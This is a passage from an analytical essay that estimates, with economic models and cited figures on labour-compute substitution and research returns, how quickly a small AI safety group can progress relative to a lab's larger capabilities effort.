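If the safety group had a tenth of both inputs, its rate would be 0.32, as in the standard model. The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, including an estimate for American manufacturing (0.7) and one for AI labs (2.58). The group has a tenth of the labour in every case.

| Elasticity σ | Rate with 1/100 of the compute | Rate with 1/10 of the compute | Rate with equal compute |
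|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2.58 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

At the same λ, a group with a tenth of the labour can therefore work at anywhere from a tenth to two thirds of the larger group's rate. If the group has plenty of compute, its shortage of labour slows it less than the standard model implies, because the larger group's extra researchers are competing for experiments. If it has little compute, its own researchers have to wait to run experiments.

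Making up for a shortage of compute takes a lot of extra labour. At σ = 1, the group with a hundredth of the compute needs ten times its present labour, as much as the whole capabilities effort has, to raise its rate from 0.18 to 0.32. At σ = 0.7, it can never reach 0.32, because even unlimited labour would raise its rate to only 0.22.

But AI researchers and experiments can run on the same chips, so a safety group that controls its own budget can move chips from one to the other. Suppose the capabilities effort splits its chips equally between the two, which is the best split when the weights are equal. The compute-poor safety group then has ten chips running researchers for every one running experiments. By shutting down nearly half its researchers and using their chips for experiments, it can raise its rate from 0.18 to 0.23. Labs do change this split quickly. *The Economics of Recursive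 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

If compute and labour are complements, a group's share of compute matters more as AI labour becomes abundant. For example, suppose σ = 0.7 and the safety group has a hundredth of the compute. If both groups' labour grows 100-fold while experiment compute stays fixed, the safety group's rate falls from 0.16 to 0.11 of the capabilities effort's. In the limit, the ratio depends only on the two groups' shares of compute. Scarce experiment compute then works like a parallelization ceiling that is a hundred times lower for the safety group, whereas a ceiling common to both fields would let the safety group catch up.

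Human time can also be the scarce input. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks that complement one another, only some of which AI can do. A 1% improvement in AI at those tasks speeds up progress by 1% times AI's share of research spending. That share shrinks as AI improves, because more of the money goes to the tasks that still need people. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and AI does half of them perfectly and at no cost, Jones's equations imply that progress per dollar rises only fourfold. If AI does 90% of the tasks this way, it rises a hundredfold. The group in *Ten people on the inside* has ten people for the remaining tasks, so it may run out of human time before it runs out of compute.

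### How easily labour replaces compute

Most economic estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI had used to argue that an explosion in AI software would soon end. With equal weights, this value implies that even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times faster than today. Across the range of economic estimates that Forethought quotes, the maximum varies from 2 to 100 times today's speed.

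Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance, so estimates of σ are higher. Forethought also thinks it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, given how much researchers could do with better ideas and smaller experiments. It concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests largely on judgement, and Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

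If that range is right, the exact value hardly matters at first for a safety group with little compute, because the table's rates for σ = 0.7 and σ = 1 are close. It would matter after a large increase in AI labour, and Forethought expects a noticeable effect on progress only once labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each observation, they estimated headcount, average wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used in research. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, and measured how much the mix shifted as relative prices changed.

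Two versions of the estimate give opposite answers. In the first, research needs computing power but not experiments of any particular size. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is then 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second, research needs experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so each experiment takes more compute as the models grow, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

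The conflict comes from what counts as the price of compute. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment near the frontier became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast that each experiment needed far more computing power. Over the same years, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that labs were using compute to replace labour if the relevant price is that of a unit of computing power, or that they could not do without experiments if it is the price of an experiment.

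Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The figures for research compute are a serious weakness in both versions. A press report put OpenAI's ratio of research spending to training spending at one to three in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a lab could run never changed.

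An incorrect ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the figure is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It stays well above 1 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but a different price calculation lowers it to 0.89, which implies that labour and compute are complements. The second version's result stays near or below zero in every check.

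The result depends on the weight of compute, α, as well as on the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill estimate α from spending, because in competitive markets it should equal the share of research money that a lab spends on compute instead of staff. They put this share at 0.59 to 0.75 for OpenAI, or about two thirds. With that weight and the Cobb-Douglas form, the compute-poor safety group's rate falls from 0.18 to 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such estimates reflect what a lab believes its inputs are worth, and the lab may be wrong.

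A weight of two thirds on compute also reduces the returns to adding AI labour alone. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three when labour grows and compute doesn't, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. The same reasoning applies to a safety group with a tenth of the larger group's labour but as much experiment compute. With r = 1.2, its long-run level would be 40% of the larger group's instead of 6%. If it also had only a tenth of the compute, its level would still be 6%.

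### Whether safety research needs less compute

These calculations assume that safety research needs compute as much as capabilities research does, but there are reasons to think it needs less. Safety research today seems to be limited more by a shortage of people than of chips, and few if any of its experiments come close to the scale of training a frontier model. Some of it may need hardly any compute. Researchers could in principle solve a large part of the alignment problem by theory alone, whereas purely theoretical progress on capabilities is harder to imagine.

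If this is right, a surge in AI labour helps safety research more than capabilities research, even if each field's share of that labour stays the same. Suppose compute has a weight of 0.2 in safety research (a guess for illustration) and two thirds in capabilities research, with λ = 0.5 and the Cobb-Douglas form. If everyone's AI labour grows 100-fold and experiment compute stays fixed, safety research speeds up 6.3-fold and capabilities research only 2.2-fold.

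But a field that depends less on compute depends more on labour, which a small safety group lacks. Suppose a larger group works on the same safety problems with the same experiment compute but ten times the labour. The small group works at 0.68 of the larger one's rate if compute has a weight of two thirds, but at only 0.40 if the weight is 0.2. A low weight on compute mainly helps groups that are even shorter of compute than of labour. With a tenth of the labour and a hundredth of the compute, the small group's relative rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.2 and 0.15 at two thirds.

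Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the clearest counterexample. Researchers at Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet for features, its internal representations of concepts, and thought it likely that the full number was orders of magnitude larger than what they had found. Finding all the features in every layer, they wrote, would take much more compute than training the model had. Safety research can therefore use enormous amounts of compute, although a complete catalogue may not be necessary for safety and later methods may need less. The result also casts doubt on estimates of safety research's compute needs that are based on current practice, since researchers with small budgets plan small experiments.

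Anthropic has also argued that it has to build frontier AI systems to do safety research on them. If so, theory and small models are not enough. But running a frontier model takes much less compute than training one. A safety group that tests the lab's newest model, or reads its internal activity, needs only enough compute to run it, because the capabilities effort has already trained it. The group needs far more if it has to retrain the model, for example to find out which part of the training made it deceptive.

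The size of the models that safety experiments need also determines which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions fits safety research better. If a small model of fixed ability is good enough, each improvement in algorithms reduces the compute that experiments need, so a safety group benefits from the capabilities effort's work. Forethought makes the same point about AI research in general. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet this has not slowed algorithmic progress. This is fairly good evidence that capabilities researchers can learn from small models, but weaker evidence that safety researchers can, because they are often worried about behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

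If safety experiments have to keep up with the frontier, a safety group with a constant share of compute can run fewer of them each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models grows four- to fivefold. A safety group whose compute grows as fast as the stock of chips could then run 18% to 34% fewer frontier-sized training experiments each year than the year before.

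Nobody can settle this from public figures, because labs don't publish what they spend experiment compute on. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates of substitution between labour and compute inconclusive and suggest better ways to get them. The most informative would be for labs to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A lab that asked its safety and capabilities managers separately would learn whether its safety group is short of researchers or compute.

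## Estimates from economic growth and the history of science

Economists have long studied how much more countries, industries and companies discover when they put more into research. Their data are about people, not AI systems, but can be used to estimate both exponents. The best-known result is about β, but how a small group's progress compares with a large group's at the same moment depends on λ.

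### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of several technologies with the research that went into them. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. If ten plant breeders raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes twenty to achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved.

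The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the whole American economy has to double every 13 years to hold growth constant. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

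Crop yields have kept growing only because research on them expanded substantially. According to an OECD volume, progress in American farm technology has also slowed by broader measures, and pests or a changing climate can't easily explain the slowdown.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by scientific articles or clinical trials, and output by years of life saved. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues report in their critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, that research productivity against various cancers and heart disease fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3.

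These trends imply values of β. If technology grows at a constant rate while research input rises, and the extra input is needed only because A is higher than before, then β is the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of technology. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) take this formula from Bloom and colleagues in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

- **Chips:** Research input grew 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.7% a year, and the number of transistors grew by about 35% a year (both continuously compounded). β is about 0.19.
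- **The American economy:** Doubling every 13 years is 5.3% a year. If technology grows by 2% a year, β is about 2.7, and if it grows by 1.5%, β is about 3.6.

The value for chips is so low because they improved about a millionfold while research productivity was falling. Each doubling of the transistor count cut research productivity by only about 12%. In the economy, with β at 2.7, each doubling of technology cut it by about 85%.

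### Disputes about the finding

Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Between 1971 and 2014, chip researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, also asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark.

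Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The two results for chips don't conflict. With β at about 0.2, the research equation implies that percentage growth per researcher falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), while the number of transistors each researcher adds rises in proportion to A^0.8. Critics and defenders can agree on the equation and still disagree about which of these measures should be called "research productivity".

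The objection has more force in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switch to counting years of life added, on the grounds that life expectancy has risen by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. Guzey and colleagues reply that if the historical pace of progress is always defined as a constant flow of ideas, research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever they achieve. They calculate that on a logarithmic definition, medical research productivity would have risen 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Safety research has no agreed scale either, so a similar study could probably find rising or falling productivity in the same record, depending on the scale it used.

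Fort and colleagues point out that productivity growth also depends on regulation, market structure and much else, so it can stay flat even while researchers find ideas as easily as ever. The forum post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also argues that economists should rule out other explanations before drawing conclusions about ideas.

To separate research from growth, Fort and colleagues matched patents to the census records of all American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data reproduce the original puzzle, with research spending rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per research dollar rose overall, and fell only among companies listed on stock exchanges, which earlier studies had often used and which account for a shrinking share of patents. Counts weighted by citations, or limited to breakthrough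 patents, rose even among listed companies.

The link between a company's patents and its later productivity growth didn't weaken either. Productivity growth not explained by patents did decline, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now gain less from one another's ideas.

This is good evidence against estimating β directly from national growth figures. It is weaker evidence that ideas in general have not become harder to find, because many ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer.

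The results for single technologies are probably more relevant to a safety group than those for the whole economy. An economy can escape diminishing returns in old fields by opening new ones. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. A group that has to solve a particular safety problem can't switch to an easier one, though it can change its approach.

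### Why the trend does not reveal λ

Even if everyone accepted the trend, it would not show how a small group compares with a large one. The version of the research equation behind these values of β has no exponent on the number of researchers, which amounts to assuming that λ is 1. With λ included, steady growth requires:

λ · (growth rate of R) = β · (growth rate of A)

The growth of research input divided by the growth of technology is therefore β/λ, not β. This ratio is the inverse of the returns to research, r, which is about 5 for chips and a little under 0.4 for the economy, with 2% growth. Any value of λ above zero fits the history equally well if β changes in proportion.

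| Assumed λ | β for chips | β for the economy | Rate of progress with a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

So the same history is compatible with a small group working at a tenth of the larger group's rate or at almost two thirds of it. Resolving the disputes over scale wouldn't narrow this range, since λ is the same on every scale.

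On this trend, if the chip industry had always had a tenth of its actual researchers, with the same growth in their numbers, it would have reached each transistor count about 34 years later than it did. For the economy, the delay would be about 43 years. Each delay is the time that research input takes to grow tenfold, which doesn't depend on λ and is long because human research grows slowly.

### Estimates of λ itself

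To estimate λ, economists have to compare research efforts of different sizes while holding the stock of existing knowledge constant. Taking logarithms of the research equation gives a straight line that they can fit to data on countries, industries or companies:

ln(new ideas) = constant + λ · ln(research input) + (1−β) · ln(stock of ideas)

Studies often measure new ideas by counting new patents. If countries that do twice as much research get about 15% more patents from the same stock of knowledge, then λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.2, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15.

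*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) reports the same value on average from a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of the estimates in earlier studies. This value implies a severe parallelization penalty. A group with a tenth of the research input would work at 63% of the larger group's rate and take only 1.6 times as long to reach a fixed goal.

They also find some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals and researchers prefer large or statistically significant results. Economists who do such reviews have a rule of thumb that publication bias roughly doubles the average estimate. If that applied to the 0.2, the real λ would be 0.1 and the small group would work at 79% of the larger one's rate.

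But the differences between the studies suggest that λ is higher than 0.2, at least when research input is measured by the number of researchers. Estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research input by labour. They are also higher when studies use instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on differences in research input that come from some outside cause. These higher estimates deserve some weight because errors in measuring research input tend to push ordinary estimates towards zero, and the technique can correct for this.

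Estimates of λ also rise when studies account for links between countries, plausibly because small countries borrow ideas from large ones. If a study ignores this borrowing, a country with few researchers seems to achieve a lot with them, and the estimate of λ is too low. A safety group could borrow in the same way only if somebody else were working on its problems.

Some choices lower the average, such as including only rich countries. Research there may already be more crowded, which would suggest that λ is lower for large efforts than for small ones. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

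Fort and colleagues more recently estimated how a company's patents changed when its own research spending changed, after removing lasting differences between companies and shocks common to all of them. The exponent rose from 0.26 in 1977 to 0.48 in 2016. A company with a tenth of another's research spending would therefore have produced patents at 55% of the other's rate in 1977, but at only 33% in 2016.

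Fort and colleagues say that these figures are not causal. Finding a promising line of research may lead a company to both spend more and patent more, which would make the exponent too high. This bias is a less plausible explanation for the rise, because it would have had to keep growing for four decades. The rise also suggests that λ is not a fixed property of research. It is unknown whether better tools caused the rise, but if the parallelization penalty can shrink this much among people, an estimate of λ from one period is a poor predictor of its value in the next.

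The next table shows how much progress a tenth of the input produces under each of these values and the 0.75 that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts.

| Basis | λ | Rate with a tenth of the input | Time to a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves, halved for publication bias | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.3 times as long |
| Sequeira and Neves, average | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| Fort and colleagues, start of period | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
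| Fort and colleagues, end of period | 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.0 times |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assumed | 0.75 | 0.18 | 5.6 times |

The same kind of regression gives a much lower β than the growth figures do. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, find that the exponent on existing knowledge, 1−β, is on average a little below 1, so β is only slightly above zero. With an illustrative β of 0.1 and λ at 0.2, r would be 2, and the long-run level of a group with a tenth of the labour would be 1% of the larger group's, compared with the 42% implied by the growth figures for the economy. Much of the gap may arise because the regressions count patents while the growth figures measure productivity, and the number of patents needed to double productivity can change over time. The gap makes the long-run level a poor basis for any argument about small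 groups.

### From countries and companies to one lab

All these estimates describe people who work for many employers, usually over decades. Copies of one model inside one lab differ from these people in ways that can raise or lower λ. The higher λ is, the less progress the small group makes relative to the rest of the lab.

Many studies use spending as a stand-in for the number of researchers, but when research budgets grow quickly, part of the money goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Suppose a 10% larger budget buys only 6% more researchers. If the true λ is 0.5, progress speeds up by about 3%, and a study based on spending finds a λ of 0.3. The small group would then seem to work at half the larger group's rate, when it actually works at about a third. The labour ratio in a lab counts AI labour directly, so λ for AI copies should be higher than spending-based estimates. Bloom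 and colleagues avoid this error by dividing spending by wages.

Correcting for differences in ability also raises λ. Ekerdt and Wu attribute half of the apparent penalty to falling average ability, which identical copies should avoid. Fort and colleagues note that Ekerdt and Wu find this decline to be temporary even among people. If "half of the penalty" means half the distance between λ and 1, a measured λ of 0.2 becomes 0.6 for researchers of equal ability. A tenth of the labour then produces 25% of the progress instead of 63%. This correction removes most of the small group's advantage, although nobody has shown that it applies equally to every estimate.

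Rival companies also repeat one another's work because they keep it secret. If five drug companies test similar compounds and none publishes its failures, the industry pays for the same failure five times. A lab can keep one shared record of failed experiments for all its copies. This pushes λ up relative to estimates for whole countries or industries, provided that the copies read and use the record.

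Estimates from within single companies already leave out some of this duplication, but they have a different bias. A company that expands its research may win patents that a rival would otherwise have obtained a few months later. Each of these patents counts fully in the company's figures but advances overall progress by only a few months, so λ for the problem as a whole is lower than those figures imply. A safety group isn't competing for patents, so only overall progress matters to it.

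The value of λ also depends on how many problems the researchers work on. A country's researchers work on thousands of unrelated problems, and newcomers can start on more, so a country could have ten times as many researchers without more duplicated work. A lab has fewer problems to work on, and identical AI copies tend to choose the same approach to each one. Both of these lower λ for AI copies, perhaps most of all in a safety group trying to solve one specific problem.

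Research spending also pays for laboratories and equipment, whereas a lab can multiply its AI researchers without buying more chips for their experiments. Fort and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers and equipment complement each other, so a shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find. If λ is 0.6 for all inputs together and experiment compute has a weight of two thirds, the exponent on AI labour alone is 0.2 in the Cobb-Douglas form. A group with a tenth of a larger group's labour but the same experiment compute would then work at 63% of the larger group's rate. With a tenth of the compute too, it would work at 25%.

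Finally, human research has grown slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5% a year, and at 5% a tenfold increase takes 47 years. In that time, universities can found new departments, and researchers can invent better instruments and divide old problems into smaller ones. Estimates that follow research over such periods partly include the effects of these adjustments. AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, by the same paper's estimate. A capabilities effort that grows tenfold in a few months has little time to reorganise, so its λ may be well below the historical values until its tools adapt. Comparisons between countries at a single moment also include the effects of adjustment, because a country with ten times as many researchers as another has usually had generations to find work for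 them.

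## Estimates for AI and software research

Most published estimates for AI research are of r, because in the simplest models r determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. A small safety group's speed depends instead on λ, and most modellers have had to assume its value. Some of the numbers below come from data on AI systems, while others come from data on different software, such as chess programs, or from a forecaster's judgement.

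### How an estimate of r comes out

The simplest method divides the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research behind it. Tadepalli applies this method to the leading AI labs.

The research input is the number of people the labs employ. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold each year, and AI labs as a group grew at a similar pace. Tadepalli uses a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.86 a year.

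The output is efficiency, meaning how little computing a model needs to do the same task equally well. The main evidence is the fall in the computing models need for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of better chips, efficiency on this test grew about 3.2-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.17. That figure rests on a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. The pooled estimate is 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92.

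r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Without the pooling, r would be 1.36. Tadepalli's 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A group with a tenth of the larger group's research input would reach 35% of the larger group's long-run level at the low end of that interval and 0.3% at the high end.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the output, because existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Prices suggest even faster progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even the 9-fold fall would put r at about 2.6 if software caused all of it, but cheaper hardware caused part of it.

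### Values from software data

Other researchers have estimated r in fields with longer records. For chess, Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish, an open-source program that volunteers and developers have improved steadily since 2013. They converted gains in playing strength into savings in computing, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, and estimated r at 0.83.

The chess case also shows how much estimates of r depend on who counts as a researcher. The input could be the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth means a lower r.

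Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists further estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The central values are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Later work relies most on the image recognition estimate, which has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its input is the number of researchers, and its output is the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a given accuracy.

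Forethought also tries a much cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought puts little weight on this result.

Ho and Whitfill later repeated the exercise for three areas of AI, using publications to measure research. They found an r of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals, and only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. They also point out that counting publications in one area leaves out work done in neighbouring areas. This would not matter if research in those areas had grown at the same rate, but nobody knows whether it did.

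### What growing compute does to r

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power each year. If the extra experiments this allowed produced part of the progress, dividing progress by the growth in the number of researchers overstates how much the researchers contributed.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year, its compute at 1.3, and its software efficiency at 1.1. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.3. If compute counts as an input with a weight of two thirds, research input grew at about 1.15 a year, and r falls to a little under 1. With that weighting, if labour grows while compute stays fixed, r falls to a third of this value, or about 0.3. The same growth figures can therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how much of the progress is due to compute.

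The lowest of these values is the most favourable for a safety group. If r for labour is 0.3, a group with a tenth of the labour and the same experiment compute would eventually reach about half the larger group's level.

Each new generation of hardware may also have given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, because some algorithms are useful only on large machines. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute and fairly small ones when there is little. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep looking for improvements among the kinds of algorithms that others have already explored.

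Forethought tries to correct for both effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and makes five adjustments:

- 1.4 to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable models. Forethought guesses that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as having four times as many copies.
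- 2.8 to 4, because developers also improve models after the main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools.
- 4 to 3, because experiment compute would no longer grow.
- 3 to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to invent algorithms for. OpenAI measured image recognition at a fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, where Epoch AI had found 9 months, so Forethought multiplies by 9/16.
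- 1.7 to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits.

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Only the starting value is a measurement of r, and it is for image recognition. The two upward adjustments nearly triple it and the three downward ones then cut the result by 70%, so a value near 1 depends a good deal on guesses that happen to offset each other.

The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small for Forethought's model, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, removing its growth would halve r, and the remaining steps would then bring it to about 0.8 instead of 1.2. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that labs cannot run more of those than before. This is reasonable, but it means that whether r is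 above 1 depends on a judgement about which experiments matter.

Forethought's earlier paper puts r at 1 to 4 as a best guess, or at 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant.

Chan and colleagues raise a further problem with the measure of output. Most estimates measure how much less compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a lab can use depends on how much compute it takes to run a model. In an appendix, Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. This would lower the 1.4 to about 1. After including other methods that reduce the compute needed to run models, Forethought puts r at 1 to 2 for efficiency alone.

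### Why λ is harder to estimate

When research and technology both grow steadily, as with chips and the economy, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. A sudden change in staffing would let them estimate the two separately. Halving a lab's staff, for example, would slow progress by half if λ is 1, but by only 13% if λ is 0.2. Researchers need such changes to estimate λ from a single field's history, but the number of AI researchers has mostly gone up.

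Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information the common trend destroys. If n is the number of observations and c is the correlation between the logarithms of research input and technology, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is:

n · (1 − c²)

They apply it to American productivity, where the correlation is 0.974, so about 67 years of data are only as informative as about three. When they fit the equation anyway, they estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a severe parallelization penalty from none. Their estimate of r is far more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided λ is above zero.

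A small λ can also make the estimate of r unreliable. Dividing one growth rate by the other works best once a field has settled into steady growth. A field with a small λ takes longer to settle because extra researchers change the pace of progress only slightly.

The only fitted values of λ for AI have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, and at 1.40 a group with a tenth of the staff would make only 4% of the progress. The more likely explanation for the high λ is that compute and researchers increased together, so the value fitted for researchers also includes the effect of compute. But λ could conceivably exceed 1 in a small new field where people build on each other's ideas.

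The value of λ also affects forecasts of how fast AI will progress, and so of how long a safety group will have, yet it is the exponent that is hardest to estimate from the data. Chan and colleagues calculate from these averages that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. If λ were 0.3 and r stayed the same, the same calculation would give about six years.

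### The values of λ in use

Forethought assumes λ = 0.6 for labour and experiment compute together. Labour has half the weight, which gives it an exponent of 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute raises the rate of progress by only 23%, a factor of 2^0.3. Forethought allows the labour exponent to range from 0.15 to 0.6. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a range of 0.14 to 1 for λ.

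Forethought cites two small surveys that offer a rough check. In the first, five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced every researcher at a lab. Their direct answers correspond on average to software progress ten times as fast. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, the result was 28 times as fast.

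In Forethought's model, the higher thinking speed accounts for a factor of 5.5. The extra copies account for the remaining factor of 1.8 in the first case and 5.1 in the second, which implies a labour exponent between 0.18 and 0.48. In the second survey, for the AI 2027 forecast, researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute, which corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.22. Adding the two exponents gives a λ of 0.4 to 0.7 for both inputs together.

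Forethought's 0.6 lies within this range. But in the surveys, a handful of people imagined what would happen with 900 times as much labour, which none of them has experienced.

The next table shows the results that the main estimates imply for a group with a tenth of the larger group's input. A dash means there is no separate value. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ are included only in the average that Chan and colleagues calculated.

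| Source | Basis | λ | r | Rate of progress (0.1^λ) | Long-run level (0.1^r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | measured | – | 0.83 | – | 0.15 |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | measured | – | 1.4 | – | 0.04 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | measured | – | 1.89 | – | 0.01 |
| Chan and colleagues, average of three AI fields | measured | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI models | measured | – | 1.07 | – | 0.09 |
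| Forethought, March 2025, fixed hardware | judged | – | 0.5 to 2 | – | 0.32 to 0.01 |
| Forethought, August 2025, a tenth of the labour, equal compute | judged | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Forethought, August 2025, a tenth of both | judged | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Surveys of AI researchers, a tenth of both | judged | 0.4 to 0.7 | – | 0.40 to 0.20 | – |
| GATE | assumed | 0.14 to 1 | – | 0.72 to 0.10 | – |

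Forethought's August 2025 model has two rows because its r of 1.2 is for fixed experiment compute. That value therefore applies to a safety group that has less labour than the larger group but the same experiment compute. If the safety group also has only a tenth of the compute, the exponent for both inputs applies, and r doubles to 2.4.

The mid-range judged values suggest that a group with a tenth of both inputs works at a fifth to two fifths of the larger group's rate, which is two to four times its share. This estimate rests almost entirely on opinion. The measured values include λ in only one case, and taken at face value, that case gives the smaller group no advantage.

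For a long time, the small group would do better than the last column suggests. With Forethought's values and equal compute, it is at 37% of the larger group's level when the larger group has improved tenfold, and at 12% when the larger group has improved a thousandfold. By that point, the small group has doubled its level seven times and the larger group ten times. Forethought equates a thousandfold gain with about three years of AI progress at the recent pace.

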